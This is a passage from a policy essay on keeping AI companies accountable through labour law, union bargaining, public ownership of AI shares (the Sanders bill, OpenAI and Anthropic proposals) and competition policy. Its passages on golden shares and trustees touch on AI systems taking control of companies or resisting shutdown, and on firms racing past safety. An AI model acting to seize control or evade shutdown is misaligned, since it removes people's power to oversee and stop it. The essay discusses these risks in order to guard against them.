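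Chinese courts have approached AI through the law on dismissal. An employer may end a contract if a major change in "objective circumstances" makes it impossible to perform. A company in Beijing switched to automated collection of map data and used this rule to dismiss a man who had collected the data by hand since 2009. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), he won because the rule is for events outside an employer's control, and adopting AI is a business decision whose risks the employer should foresee and bear.

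A Hangzhou court reasoned similarly in the case of Zhou, a quality supervisor who checked AI output until AI models took over his work. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company offered him a lower post and a pay cut from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan a month. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered him 311,695 yuan. The court found the dismissal unlawful and the alternative job unreasonable. Wang's *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (2026) puts the court-ordered compensation at over 260,000 yuan, a little more than ten months of his old salary. Even if that came on top of the company's offer, the total would be less than two years of his old salary.

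The rulings therefore make replacing someone with AI more expensive but don't prohibit it. The cost can be low. A Guangzhou designer won an extra 35,000 yuan, about $5,200, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Employers also have lawful alternatives. They can negotiate a departure, or they can follow the procedures in a separate article that permits collective redundancies after "major technological innovation", so dismissing a whole department may be easier to defend than dismissing one employee.

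### Where the bargaining power comes from

A union's power depends on how much a strike costs the employer. When dockworkers stopped work for three days in October 2024, they closed container ports from Maine to Texas, and cargo owners had few other places to send their ships. It also helped that Donald Trump backed the union's position on automation after a meeting that December, as Just Style recounts. In Las Vegas, hotels settled with their workers about a week before a Formula One race filled their rooms. The Hollywood writers' strike lasted 148 days, partly because studios had finished shows to release during the strike.

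AI directly reduces what a strike costs an employer. Suppose a strike would cost $10 million a day for 30 days. The employer should be willing to concede up to $300 million to avoid it. If AI could keep 90 percent of the business running, the same strike would cost $30 million, and the union could win only a tenth as much. A credible ability to replace workers would weaken the union's bargaining position even before the employer replaced anyone.

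The actors' 2026 contract prohibits studios from using a performer's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. This may be the most important AI clause in the contract, because it protects the strike leverage actors need to win the others. But it covers only replicas of real people, so a studio facing a strike might instead use a synthetic performer who resembles nobody.

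Works councils lose less, because their power comes from statute and German law already forbids them to strike. Chinese workers also rely on the state, but it gives them much weaker protection. The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026) describes the government promoting AI while encouraging companies to hold off on layoffs. Eli Friedman, a labour scholar at Cornell, told NPR that the state lacks the capacity to enforce its labour laws rigorously and has little interest in doing so. China has no independent unions, so if officials decided that AI mattered more than jobs, workers could do little to resist.

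### Whether early gains last

One reply is that unions should win what they can now, because employers find it hard to take back an established right. The writers' 2023 rules, for example, survived the 2026 talks intact. American labour law also helps by generally requiring employers to keep most of an expired contract's terms while the two sides negotiate. But if they reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can impose its final offer, and a union that can't mount an effective strike can do little to deter it.

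The ports provide a much longer test. Since 1960, shipping companies have paid East Coast dockworkers a royalty on containers that union members didn't pack or unpack. (West Coast dockworkers made their own mechanisation agreement the same year.) The 2025 contract continues the royalty, which has now lasted more than six decades. But the rate for a full container ship is still $1 a ton, and a dollar buys about a tenth of what it did in 1960. Growth in trade made up for some of that loss. The royalty wasn't meant to bring back the work of loading cargo by hand, and most of that work never returned.

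Unions could improve on this by linking payments to wages and by writing staffing rules that don't expire. Most of their current gains will expire. The writers' contract ends in May 2030, the actors' in June and the dockworkers' in September, and the port contract limits its main bans to its own term. Statutory rights last longer, but some depend on the employer having enough staff. A German company that used automation to cut its workforce to 20 could carry out its next reorganisation without owing the remaining employees a social plan.

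### Who the agreements leave out

Unions represented 11.1 percent of American employees in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 5.9 percent of private-sector employees were members. In finance and professional services, where AI can do much of the office work, membership was about 1 percent in 2023. Works councils in Germany cover a larger share of employees, but fewer than half of those in the private sector.

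Newcomers do badly even where unions are strong. A dockworker who started in October 2024 earned $27 an hour, or 60 percent of the top rate. One who starts in October 2029 will earn $30, less than half of the top rate by then, and will need four years with enough hours worked to reach it. Court rulings on dismissal and severance clauses don't help people who are never hired, and in China nearly one in six people aged 16 to 24 couldn't find work in June 2026. Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, has proposed that companies submit an employment impact assessment before using AI to replace workers on a large scale. Such an assessment could count the jobs a company would stop offering as well as the dismissals.

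Employers outside the agreement are a harder problem. A new studio that makes films entirely with AI has no obligations to the actors' union unless it signs the contract. Studios that have signed can still move into formats with weaker terms. If they start making "vertical" phone dramas on a large scale and can't agree on terms with the union, the union's remedy is to publish recommendations for actors negotiating on their own.

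Some contracts reduce this leakage by continuing to cover work after another company takes it over. Until 2030, a shipping line that sells the trailers used to move containers must require the buyer to keep using ILA members to repair them. The Culinary Workers Union went further and by 2025 had organised every major casino on the Las Vegas Strip, leaving no large non-union competitor there. Hotels and ports have to operate where their guests and ships arrive, but an insurer's claims staff could win the same clauses and still lose their work to a competitor in another country.

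## Spreading ownership of AI capital

People who lose their jobs to AI can no longer strike, but they could still influence AI companies by owning part of them. In 2026, politicians and AI companies proposed several ways to give the public a stake, from investment accounts for every adult to a federal fund that would own half the industry.

Shareholders can vote against a merger or help replace the board, but a payment gives people no say in what companies do. Much of the debate, however, is about how much money people would get.

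### What oil states show about living on payments

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil. It doesn't need much tax from its citizens, and it can use the resource income to keep elites and the army loyal. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect states that rely on AI profits to respond to similar incentives.

They argue that redistribution could worsen this by making the state, rather than the economy, responsible for protecting people. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Nobody starves, but the state has "gained economic leverage over humans" because citizens now rely on it for their income as well as for protection from the companies, while it no longer relies on their taxes.

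Oil states offer some evidence. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 with data going back to 1800 for some countries. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as their resource income grew, so part of Ross's pattern may come from differences that existed before these countries produced oil.

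Norway and Equatorial Guinea fit that explanation. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969. It puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad, and parliament aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3 percent a year. That spending covers roughly a fifth to a quarter of the budget, so the government still depends on taxing people who work. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang took power in a coup in 1979 and was still ruling when oil production took off in the 1990s. Average income soared, but most people stayed poor, and Obiang kept power for decades more.

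Timor-Leste is harder for the rentier argument to explain. It is poor, and a petroleum fund pays for most of its budget, yet its governments regularly lose elections and leave office. It has also been withdrawing more from the fund than the fund can sustain.

Governments can cut the payments from a public fund even when its principal is protected, as happened in Alaska. Since 1976, the state's constitution has protected the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue, but it doesn't protect the annual dividend to residents. In 1999, 83 percent of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend anyway, because falling oil prices had caused a budget deficit. The state's supreme court ruled that the dividend had to compete with other spending. The dividend fell from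 $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025.

Alaskans could absorb the cut because most of them had other income. None of these places resembles a state that barely needs its citizens to work. Qatar comes closer, since foreigners do most of the work there and citizens pay no income tax. In 2024, Qatari voters approved a proposal to abolish national legislative elections, which the country had held only once. The vote is what Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but it doesn't prove that comfort destroys political influence, because Qatar was never a democracy.

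### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders released the most detailed ownership plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. The U.S. Senate bill would make large AI companies pay a tax in shares instead of cash. It covers companies with more than $200 million in annual revenue from AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so chipmakers would have to pay as well as AI developers.

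Each company would issue enough new shares for a federal fund to own 50 percent. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing owner's stake. If founders held a class of shares with extra votes, the fund would get half of that class too.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business, so that the public would get half of only the AI business. That is very little time. AT&T took about two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to in 1982, even though its local and long-distance services were easier to tell apart than Google's search engine and the AI inside it.

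Sanders calls the tax one-time, but a company would owe more shares whenever it issued new ones, including to employees. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it already in the fund, raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund's half has risen from $50 billion to $55 billion. The extra $5 billion comes from the earlier private owners, whose holding falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. The rule stops companies from diluting the public's stake, but it also works like a 50 percent tax on raising money by selling shares. AI companies raise a lot of money, so many would probably borrow instead.

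An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would choose seven commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. Commissioners would serve five years, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, although Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have weakened such protections against removal.

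The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it. Half the votes would be enough to block a merger and, at a listed company, usually enough to elect most of the directors, because many small investors don't vote. At a private company whose owners all vote, half the votes could lead to deadlock.

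Sanders said that commissioners could stop decisions likely to cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). But a clause in the bill could prevent them from doing so, because it forbids the commission from voting in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. If the commission made one developer delay a model that could replace accountants, a rival could sell a similar one, but making both delay would arguably break the rule. The clause protects customers from a government cartel, but the drafters would need to add an exception for safety and employment.

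### Working out the dividend

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, bases its estimate of the promised payments on 5 percent of $7 trillion a year. That is $350 billion, or roughly $1,030 each for about 340 million people.

Payments from the fund aren't guaranteed, because Congress would have to vote for them each year and could spend the money on housing or health care instead. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, but no payout may require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call reported that the fund couldn't sell shares at all, although the bill doesn't clearly forbid sales for other reasons.

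The money would therefore have to come from the companies' dividends. Private owners would hold the other half of the shares and receive equal dividends, so the companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get $350 billion. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. If AI companies paid dividends worth 0.5 percent of their value, each American would get about $100. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies aren't profitable yet.

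### Smaller stakes, accounts and promises

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the fund would invest in AI developers and companies that use AI, and that households could receive the returns. Including companies that use AI is sensible, because insurers and banks may gain more from replacing their staff than developers gain from selling them the models. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and OpenAI has not settled who would vote the fund's shares.

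By July, OpenAI was discussing giving the government 5 percent of its shares, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values that stake at $42.6 billion. That is about $125 per person, which would pay around $6 a year at Sanders's payout rate. OpenAI wants other AI companies to give similar stakes, but even ten such stakes would pay each person only about $60 a year.

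President Trump likes the idea of a voluntary stake. In June he told reporters that "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. The most likely model is the stake of nearly 10 percent that the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. That deal gives the government no board seat and requires it to vote with the board on most matters. A similar deal with OpenAI would let the public share in the profits but give it little say in how the company is run.

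Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mentions "universal capital accounts" in one sentence of his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) gives the details. The federal government already funds investment accounts for some newborns. Anthropic proposes extending them first to young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens, then to all working-age adults. Holders could withdraw money for retraining or moving house, and the accounts could hold shares in AI companies.

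Individual accounts partly answer the shifted burden argument, because a government would find it harder to take back property than to cut a payment. But they grow slowly, as Anthropic concedes. A deposit of $1,000 growing at 6 percent a year above inflation would be worth about $5,700 after 30 years. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and the company that manages an index fund normally votes the fund's shares, so millions of people could own AI shares without voting on anything.

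Britain has few large AI companies of its own to take a stake in. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the Labour MP Liam Byrne instead proposes a permanent National AI Dividend Fund, which would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data helps to create private value. The government could bargain with electricity, for example, since Microsoft has been offered grid connection dates as late as 2033. This gives Britain some power over data centres on its own land, but much less over the American companies that decide what the models do.

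*The Windfall Clause* (2020), an older proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, suggests that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous profits, without transferring shares. Under its example schedule, a company would donate nothing until its annual profit exceeded 0.1 percent of world output, then 1 percent of the profit above that line, with the rate rising to 50 percent at much higher levels. With world output at $115 trillion, a company that made $500 billion would donate about $3.9 billion, or less than 50 cents for each person on Earth. The proposal's advantage is that companies may agree to it, since the promise costs them nothing today.

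| Proposal | Who holds the shares? | Who votes them? | Can the holder sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | A federal fund | Seven commissioners | Not to fund payouts; otherwise unclear |
| OpenAI's wealth fund | A public fund | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Trump's voluntary stakes | The government, or perhaps citizens' accounts | Unsettled; at Intel, the government mostly follows the board | Unsettled; the government may sell its Intel shares |
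| Anthropic's capital accounts | Individuals, mostly through investment funds | Usually the fund manager | Yes, when holders may withdraw money |
| Byrne's UK fund | A public fund | Whoever Parliament puts in charge | The fund would be permanent, but Parliament could change its rules |
| Windfall Clause | The company's existing owners | Those owners | Yes |

### Objections to public stakes

A government that owned AI shares would profit from the companies it regulates. Axios pointed out that the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models while the company was offering the government a stake. If the government held that stake, a strict decision would cost it money. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, told Reuters that the government might care more about whether "its investment pays off" than about the public interest, according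 to The Financial Express.

One reply is that the federal government already has this conflict, because it takes 21 percent of corporate profits in tax, which is a bit like owning a non-voting fifth of every profitable company. But a stake in five AI companies would tempt officials much more to favour those companies, whereas the tax covers the whole economy and gives them little to gain from favouring any one company. Separating the fund from the regulator would help, and Sanders's commission partly does this, but the same president would appoint the heads of both.

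Voters would have a conflict of interest too. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the payment under the Sanders bill would fall by about $100 a person. Companies could remind every household of that before an election. Dividends create support for the fund, as in Alaska, but they could also create opposition to regulating the companies it owns.

Some critics think OpenAI is offering shares in order to get friendlier regulation. An investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that elected representatives must make the rules. The company's motives matter less than its terms, and a legislature could accept the shares while refusing to promise anything about regulation in return. If regulators do become friendlier, a smaller gift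 is a better deal for the company.

The fund would also depend on one industry. Prospect describes how Nvidia invests in AI companies that use the money to buy Nvidia's chips, which makes it hard to tell how much of the boom is real. Sanders's office replies that if share prices fell, the companies would bear the losses. The government would lose no cash, because it would have paid nothing for the shares, but people who relied on the payments would lose income. Supporters could also argue that AI shares suit people who worry about losing their jobs to AI, since the shares should do best when AI replaces the most workers.

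Spreading a public fund's money across industries would make its income safer but give the public less voting power in each company. Norway's fund owns shares in thousands of companies and normally may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any one. In November 2025, it voted against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, where it owned about 1 percent, but the package passed easily. To own enough of a company to block such a decision, a fund has to accept much more risk from that company.

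Analysts quoted by The Center Square warned that the Sanders bill would drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still count a company that moved abroad as American if its old shareholders held most of it, or if people in the United States ran it and it kept substantial business there. That should deter companies from moving only on paper, but investors could still fund new companies in places such as Abu Dhabi or Singapore.

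### What happened to the English landowners

More basically, owners may not keep their power once they no longer contribute much. Duvenaud used the English aristocracy to make this point against Davidson, who expects the income from AI to go to human owners. In the mid-nineteenth century, a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain and had a formal veto over any law through the House of Lords.

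Britain's landowners lost influence as factories and trade produced more of the country's income. Parliament repealed the tariffs on imported grain in 1846, and cheap American wheat later pushed down rents. In 1909, the Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and high incomes. The government called an election, stayed in office and passed the budget. After another election, it threatened to have the king appoint hundreds of new lords. The Lords gave way in 1911. They lost their veto over taxes and spending and could only delay most other laws.

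These families declined slowly, and they lost their influence much sooner than their wealth. Some are still very rich, and Davidson could fairly cite them as proof that owners can live well for generations after they stop being useful.

The comparison is less worrying for a public fund because the landowners were a small minority whom millions of other voters had reason to tax. If everyone owned the AI companies, no larger group could outvote the owners. But voters in 1911 could also strike, and the government needed them in its factories and army. A public that had only its votes and shares would rely on officials and courts to honour both.

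### Turning shares into a veto

A public veto requires shares that people can't sell. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies and let them sell the vouchers immediately. Many people needed cash and sold cheaply, and managers and a few investors gained control of the companies. Alaska's Native corporations are a better model than the state's oil fund. Congress created them in 1971 as part of a settlement of Alaska Native land claims, and gave eligible Alaska Natives shares in them. Shareholders can vote and leave their shares to their heirs, but they can't sell them. The ban on sales was due to expire in 1991, but Congress feared that outsiders would buy the corporations, so it extended the ban until a corporation's own shareholders vote to lift it.

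The veto should cover a few named decisions, so that the public doesn't have to win every board election. In 2025, the United States made a "golden share" in US Steel a condition of letting Nippon Steel buy the company. The share pays no dividend but lets the government block certain plant closures and a move abroad. That September, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant, reportedly after officials threatened to use the share. A golden share in an AI company could provide a veto over giving an AI system control of the company, moving its models to another country or removing people's ability to shut them down.

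A golden share, which lets its holder veto certain company decisions, protects the public only if the public controls it. The president holds the veto rights over US Steel and could waive them in return for a favour. Citizens could instead elect trustees to hold the veto, on a different date from the presidential election. A constitutional amendment could stop a later Congress from abolishing this arrangement. Publishing the trustees' votes, as the Sanders bill requires for its commissioners, would let people see when the trustees gave in to pressure.

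The income needs separate protection. In 2003, the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed that Nigeria pay its oil revenue directly to citizens, so that the government would have to tax them to get it back. An AI fund could likewise pay a fixed share of its income to individuals automatically, without an annual vote that a governor could veto. Politicians would have to justify every tax they asked for. The government could still seize the fund, but it would have to do so openly.

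Even a well-designed veto depends on someone carrying it out. If a company ignored the trustees, a judge could order it to comply, but the order would be useless if only the company's own AI could operate the data centre. The trustees would need their own engineers, with the access and training to shut the systems down, and regular drills to prove that they can.

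## Reducing dependence on a few AI providers through competition policy

Most people deal with AI companies as customers. Unlike shareholders, they can't vote against a company's plans, so their main threat is to leave. Competition policy tries to keep that threat credible. Many customers are institutions that people rely on, such as hospitals, newspapers and ministries. If a ministry can't leave its AI supplier, voters can replace the minister without changing much about how the ministry works.

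### How dependence becomes power

A provider whose customers can't leave may raise its prices, change its terms, refuse service or favour its own products. Broadcom bought VMware, whose software many companies use to run their servers, then stopped selling permanent licences and moved customers to subscriptions. AT&T told a court in 2024 that Broadcom had proposed raising its yearly bill by 1,050 percent. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic cut off most of the paid direct access that Windsurf, a coding start-up, had to its Claude models. The press had reported that Anthropic's rival OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf.

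It can be harder to see when a company favours its own products. *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, repeats the regulator's finding that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. That software therefore costs more to run on a rival's cloud, however efficient the rival is.

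Dependence on a few providers can do harm even when none of them abuses its position. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a Microsoft outage from 12 to 14 November 2026 that affected government services, healthcare, schools and policing.

### From chips to applications

The AI supply chain starts with a few chip companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company selling the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia designs most of the ones used for AI. Analysts have usually put Nvidia's share at 80 percent or more, but the figure depends on whether they count the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

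Figures for cloud providers, which rent out those chips, are more reliable. Kirkwood gives Amazon Web Services (AWS) about 28 percent of the world market, Microsoft's Azure 21 percent and Google 14 percent. In Britain, according to the CMA, AWS and Microsoft each receive up to 40 percent of customers' cloud spending.

People don't agree on how to measure market share for AI models, since one company may have the most users and another the most revenue. At the end of 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, so its estimate may be biased. Menlo also estimated OpenAI's share at 50 percent in 2023, which suggests that leaders in this market can lose their position quickly.

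Thousands of companies sell applications, but those with popular products can add their own AI to them, as Microsoft did by adding its assistant, Copilot, to Word and Excel. Google operates at every stage of the AI supply chain, from designing chips to putting its Gemini models into its search engine.

### What the usual measure leaves out

Regulators often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. If four companies have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If a court splits the largest company in half, the index falls to 2,200. The American merger guidelines of 2023 classified any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

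The result depends on which geographic market the regulator uses. In Kirkwood's worldwide figures, the three largest cloud providers contribute 1,421 points, and the total stays below 1,600 if no other provider has more than 4 percent. But if AWS and Microsoft each had the full 40 percent of the British market, they alone would contribute 3,200.

The index also leaves out the cost of switching. Suppose two companies offer a hospital equally good AI services for $1 million a year, and it already uses one of them. Moving to the other would cost $1.5 million in engineering, testing and staff training. If the hospital plans three years ahead, its current provider can charge almost $500,000 a year more than the rival before the hospital would save money by switching. It could do so whether the index was 3,000 or 2,200. Conversely, even a dominant model developer has little power over programmers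 whose coding tool lets them choose a model from a menu.

### Reviewing mergers and partnerships

Merger review lets a regulator stop competitors from merging, but large AI deals often avoid it because neither company formally buys the other. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), studied three such deals: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff counted more than $20 billion of investment in them and noted that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

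In return for their money, the cloud companies received equity in the developers or a share of their revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers also promised to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The FTC warned that such deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, and could make it costly for a developer to switch cloud providers.

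The staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and their report imposed no requirements. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, partly dissented in a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025) and became chair three days later. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called the report's significance uncertain under the new administration.

In March 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it couldn't review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The CMA had earlier taken a broader view of what counts as a merger when it reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a start-up. Microsoft had hired Inflection's founders and much of its staff and licensed its technology, and the CMA treated this as a merger but cleared it. Legislators could remove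 the doubt about which deals qualify by requiring review of any large deal that gives a cloud company exclusivity or a say in a developer's decisions, even if the cloud company buys no shares. Reviewing deals would still not address companies that grew large without them.

### Separating companies and making them serve rivals

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) show that several parts of the AI supply chain are highly concentrated and that some companies are powerful in more than one. They would supplement antitrust cases with the kind of rules governments have long imposed on railways, telephone networks and other utilities. In a shorter version, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they argue that concentration can hold back investment and innovation, harm users and threaten national security.

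One of their tools is structural separation, which bars a company from owning businesses at two stages of the supply chain. In 1906, for example, Congress prohibited American railways from carrying most goods that they had produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could starve other mines of wagons. A similar rule for AI would stop a cloud company from developing models that compete with its customers' models. (The Sanders bill also splits companies, but to give the public half of the AI business.)

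Separation removes the motive for favouritism, so a regulator doesn't have to catch each instance of it. But it would also end savings such as those Google gets from designing chips for its own models. If it banned cloud companies from holding shares in AI developers, it would cut those developers off from some of their biggest investors. It also wouldn't lower the Herfindahl index, because if Google sold Gemini, its cloud business and Gemini would each keep the same share of their own markets.

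A duty to serve all customers fairly prohibits a company from giving its own products better prices or access, without breaking the company up. Under a strict version, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf just because a competitor might buy it. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Gatekeepers in the Cloud* proposes a duty of "cloud neutrality" under EU law. It also proposes barring large providers from tying customers to their systems for managing logins and permissions.

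This remedy poses a particular problem for AI because a provider sometimes ought to refuse service. A company that discovers a customer using its model to design a toxin shouldn't have to keep serving that customer during a legal dispute. But if the law accepts any safety concern as a reason to refuse, a provider can cite safety to hurt a rival. The law could let a provider suspend a customer immediately, as long as it gave written reasons and an outside body could quickly reverse the decision.

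### Making it cheaper to leave

Data portability lets customers take their data to another provider. Interoperability lets products from different companies work together, so a customer can replace one part without replacing everything. The EU's Data Act, whose switching rules took effect in September 2025, gives customers of cloud services and online software a legal right to both. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching.

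DLA Piper (2025) explains that the ban covers fees for moving data out but not penalties for ending a contract early, and that the Act is unclear about how large those penalties can be. A provider could therefore recover part of a banned fee by raising the penalty. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*, providers may still be able to charge customers who use several clouds at once. Faegre Drinker (2025) says that the old provider must supply information, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but doesn't have to rebuild the service on the new provider's system.

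Rebuilding may cost more than moving the data. If the hospital stored a million gigabytes and its provider charged five cents per gigabyte to move them, the fee would be $50,000, a thirtieth of the hospital's $1.5 million switching cost. AI adds to that cost because a new model may answer the same instructions differently, so the hospital would have to repeat its safety tests. The hospital might also have paid to adapt the old model to its own records, and the provider could argue that the adapted model contains trade secrets, which the Act lets providers withhold.

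AI may also make switching cheaper. The CMA expects coding agents to reduce the engineering work at least somewhat, and reports that AWS and Microsoft have been adopting standards that let AI agents connect to their clouds. An agent that could rewrite the hospital's software in a week might do more to help the hospital switch providers than the ban on fees.

### What regulators have ordered

| Decision | What companies must do | What remains undecided |
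|---|---|---|
| EU designation of AWS and Azure, 8 December 2026 | Comply with the Digital Markets Act within six months, including rules on data portability and switching between software | Amazon's planned court challenge, and whether the Act's rules suit cloud services |
| UK package on cloud services, 31 March 2026 | Nothing binding; AWS and Microsoft said they would cut fees and connect their clouds to each other and to Google's | Whether the CMA will demand more |
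| UK proposal to designate Microsoft's business software, 16 October 2026 | Nothing yet | The final decision, due by 13 February 2027 |
| US order in the Google search case, 2025 | Google may not make exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, and must share some search data with competitors | The appeals that Google and the government filed in early 2026 |

The Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. Normally a company qualifies partly by having 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is hard to count for a service that sells mainly to other businesses. The European Commission therefore had to investigate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services individually, which took a year. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it found that proprietary technical features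 make switching difficult and that large investments in AI reinforce the companies' position. Gatekeepers that break the rules can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Foo (2026), in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU's Big Tech gatekeeper rules*, reports that Amazon will go to court and that Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but a customer that moved from Azure to Google could have fewer rights if it later wanted to leave Google.

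Britain has relied more on negotiation. AWS and Microsoft told the CMA they would drop data transfer fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days after the customer decides to leave. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) notes that these steps aren't formal undertakings. Mark Boost, who runs the smaller British cloud company Civo, told IT Pro that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact". In October, the CMA said in *Business software and cloud services* (2026) that the two companies could do more, and in November it began gathering evidence on tools that developers use to manage permissions and run applications.

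The CMA opened a formal investigation partly because it had seen no material progress on Microsoft's software prices. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reports that the proposed designation covers Microsoft's position in operating systems for PCs and servers, office software, security software and databases. The CMA also plans to examine whether other AI providers can compete fairly with Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) would not itself change any price or product, because the regulator would have to impose specific requirements afterwards.

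In the American case, Judge Amit Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google may still pay phone makers to install Gemini, as long as the deal isn't exclusive. None of the four decisions imposes duties on OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Whether competition makes AI companies less careful

More competition limits what any one company can impose on its customers, but it may push every company to take more risks. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team could improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. Adding teams could increase the danger, as could telling them how close their rivals were. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, which doesn't describe a market where several companies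 sell similar products for years.

A 2013 study by Victor Bennett and colleagues of 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State found that private garages facing more competition passed more cars. Drivers wanted to pass, but the pollution mostly harmed other people. Competition could similarly push AI companies to let agents act without a person's approval if employers prefer agents that act immediately. When the customer would suffer the harm, as when a model leaks a law firm's files, competition should instead reward caution.

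A monopoly would charge more for AI, and its extra profit would work like an automation levy that the company kept. The high prices would protect some workers from replacement if the company had to charge every customer the same. But a company that knew its customers well could set a different price for each, and it would have reason to price below the cost of human labor because it makes no money from tasks that people keep doing. If an employer pays $125 for work that AI can do for $2, the monopolist could charge $120 and still win the job.

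A market with few AI companies could be easier to supervise, since inspectors can watch three companies more closely than thirty. But the companies would be harder to punish. A government can hardly shut down the only company whose software runs its hospitals, so threatening to do so would have little effect.

The choice of remedy can reduce this conflict. Helping hospitals and ministries switch between existing providers gives them more bargaining power without adding another company to the race to build the most advanced models, whereas subsidising a new developer of such models adds one. Either way, rules on safety and human review should apply to every provider, so that none can win customers by dropping these protections. The government would usually have to set the rules, because competitors that privately agreed to delay a product could be breaking antitrust law.

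### If only a few companies can afford to compete

Breaking up providers may not work if AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several. Suppose a leading model costs $10 billion a year to develop and almost nothing to run per extra customer. One company with a billion customers needs $10 a year from each to cover development, while five companies that each spend as much and serve 200 million customers need $50. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, based on a conversation with Narechania, warns that rising development costs could leave the industry with one company or a handful.

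There is evidence against the argument that AI models are a natural monopoly. Sitaraman writes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat American rivals' models with a fraction of their resources. Running models is also far from free, so size is less of an advantage than in the example. The argument is more convincing for the machines that make advanced chips, where ASML has had no commercial rival for years.

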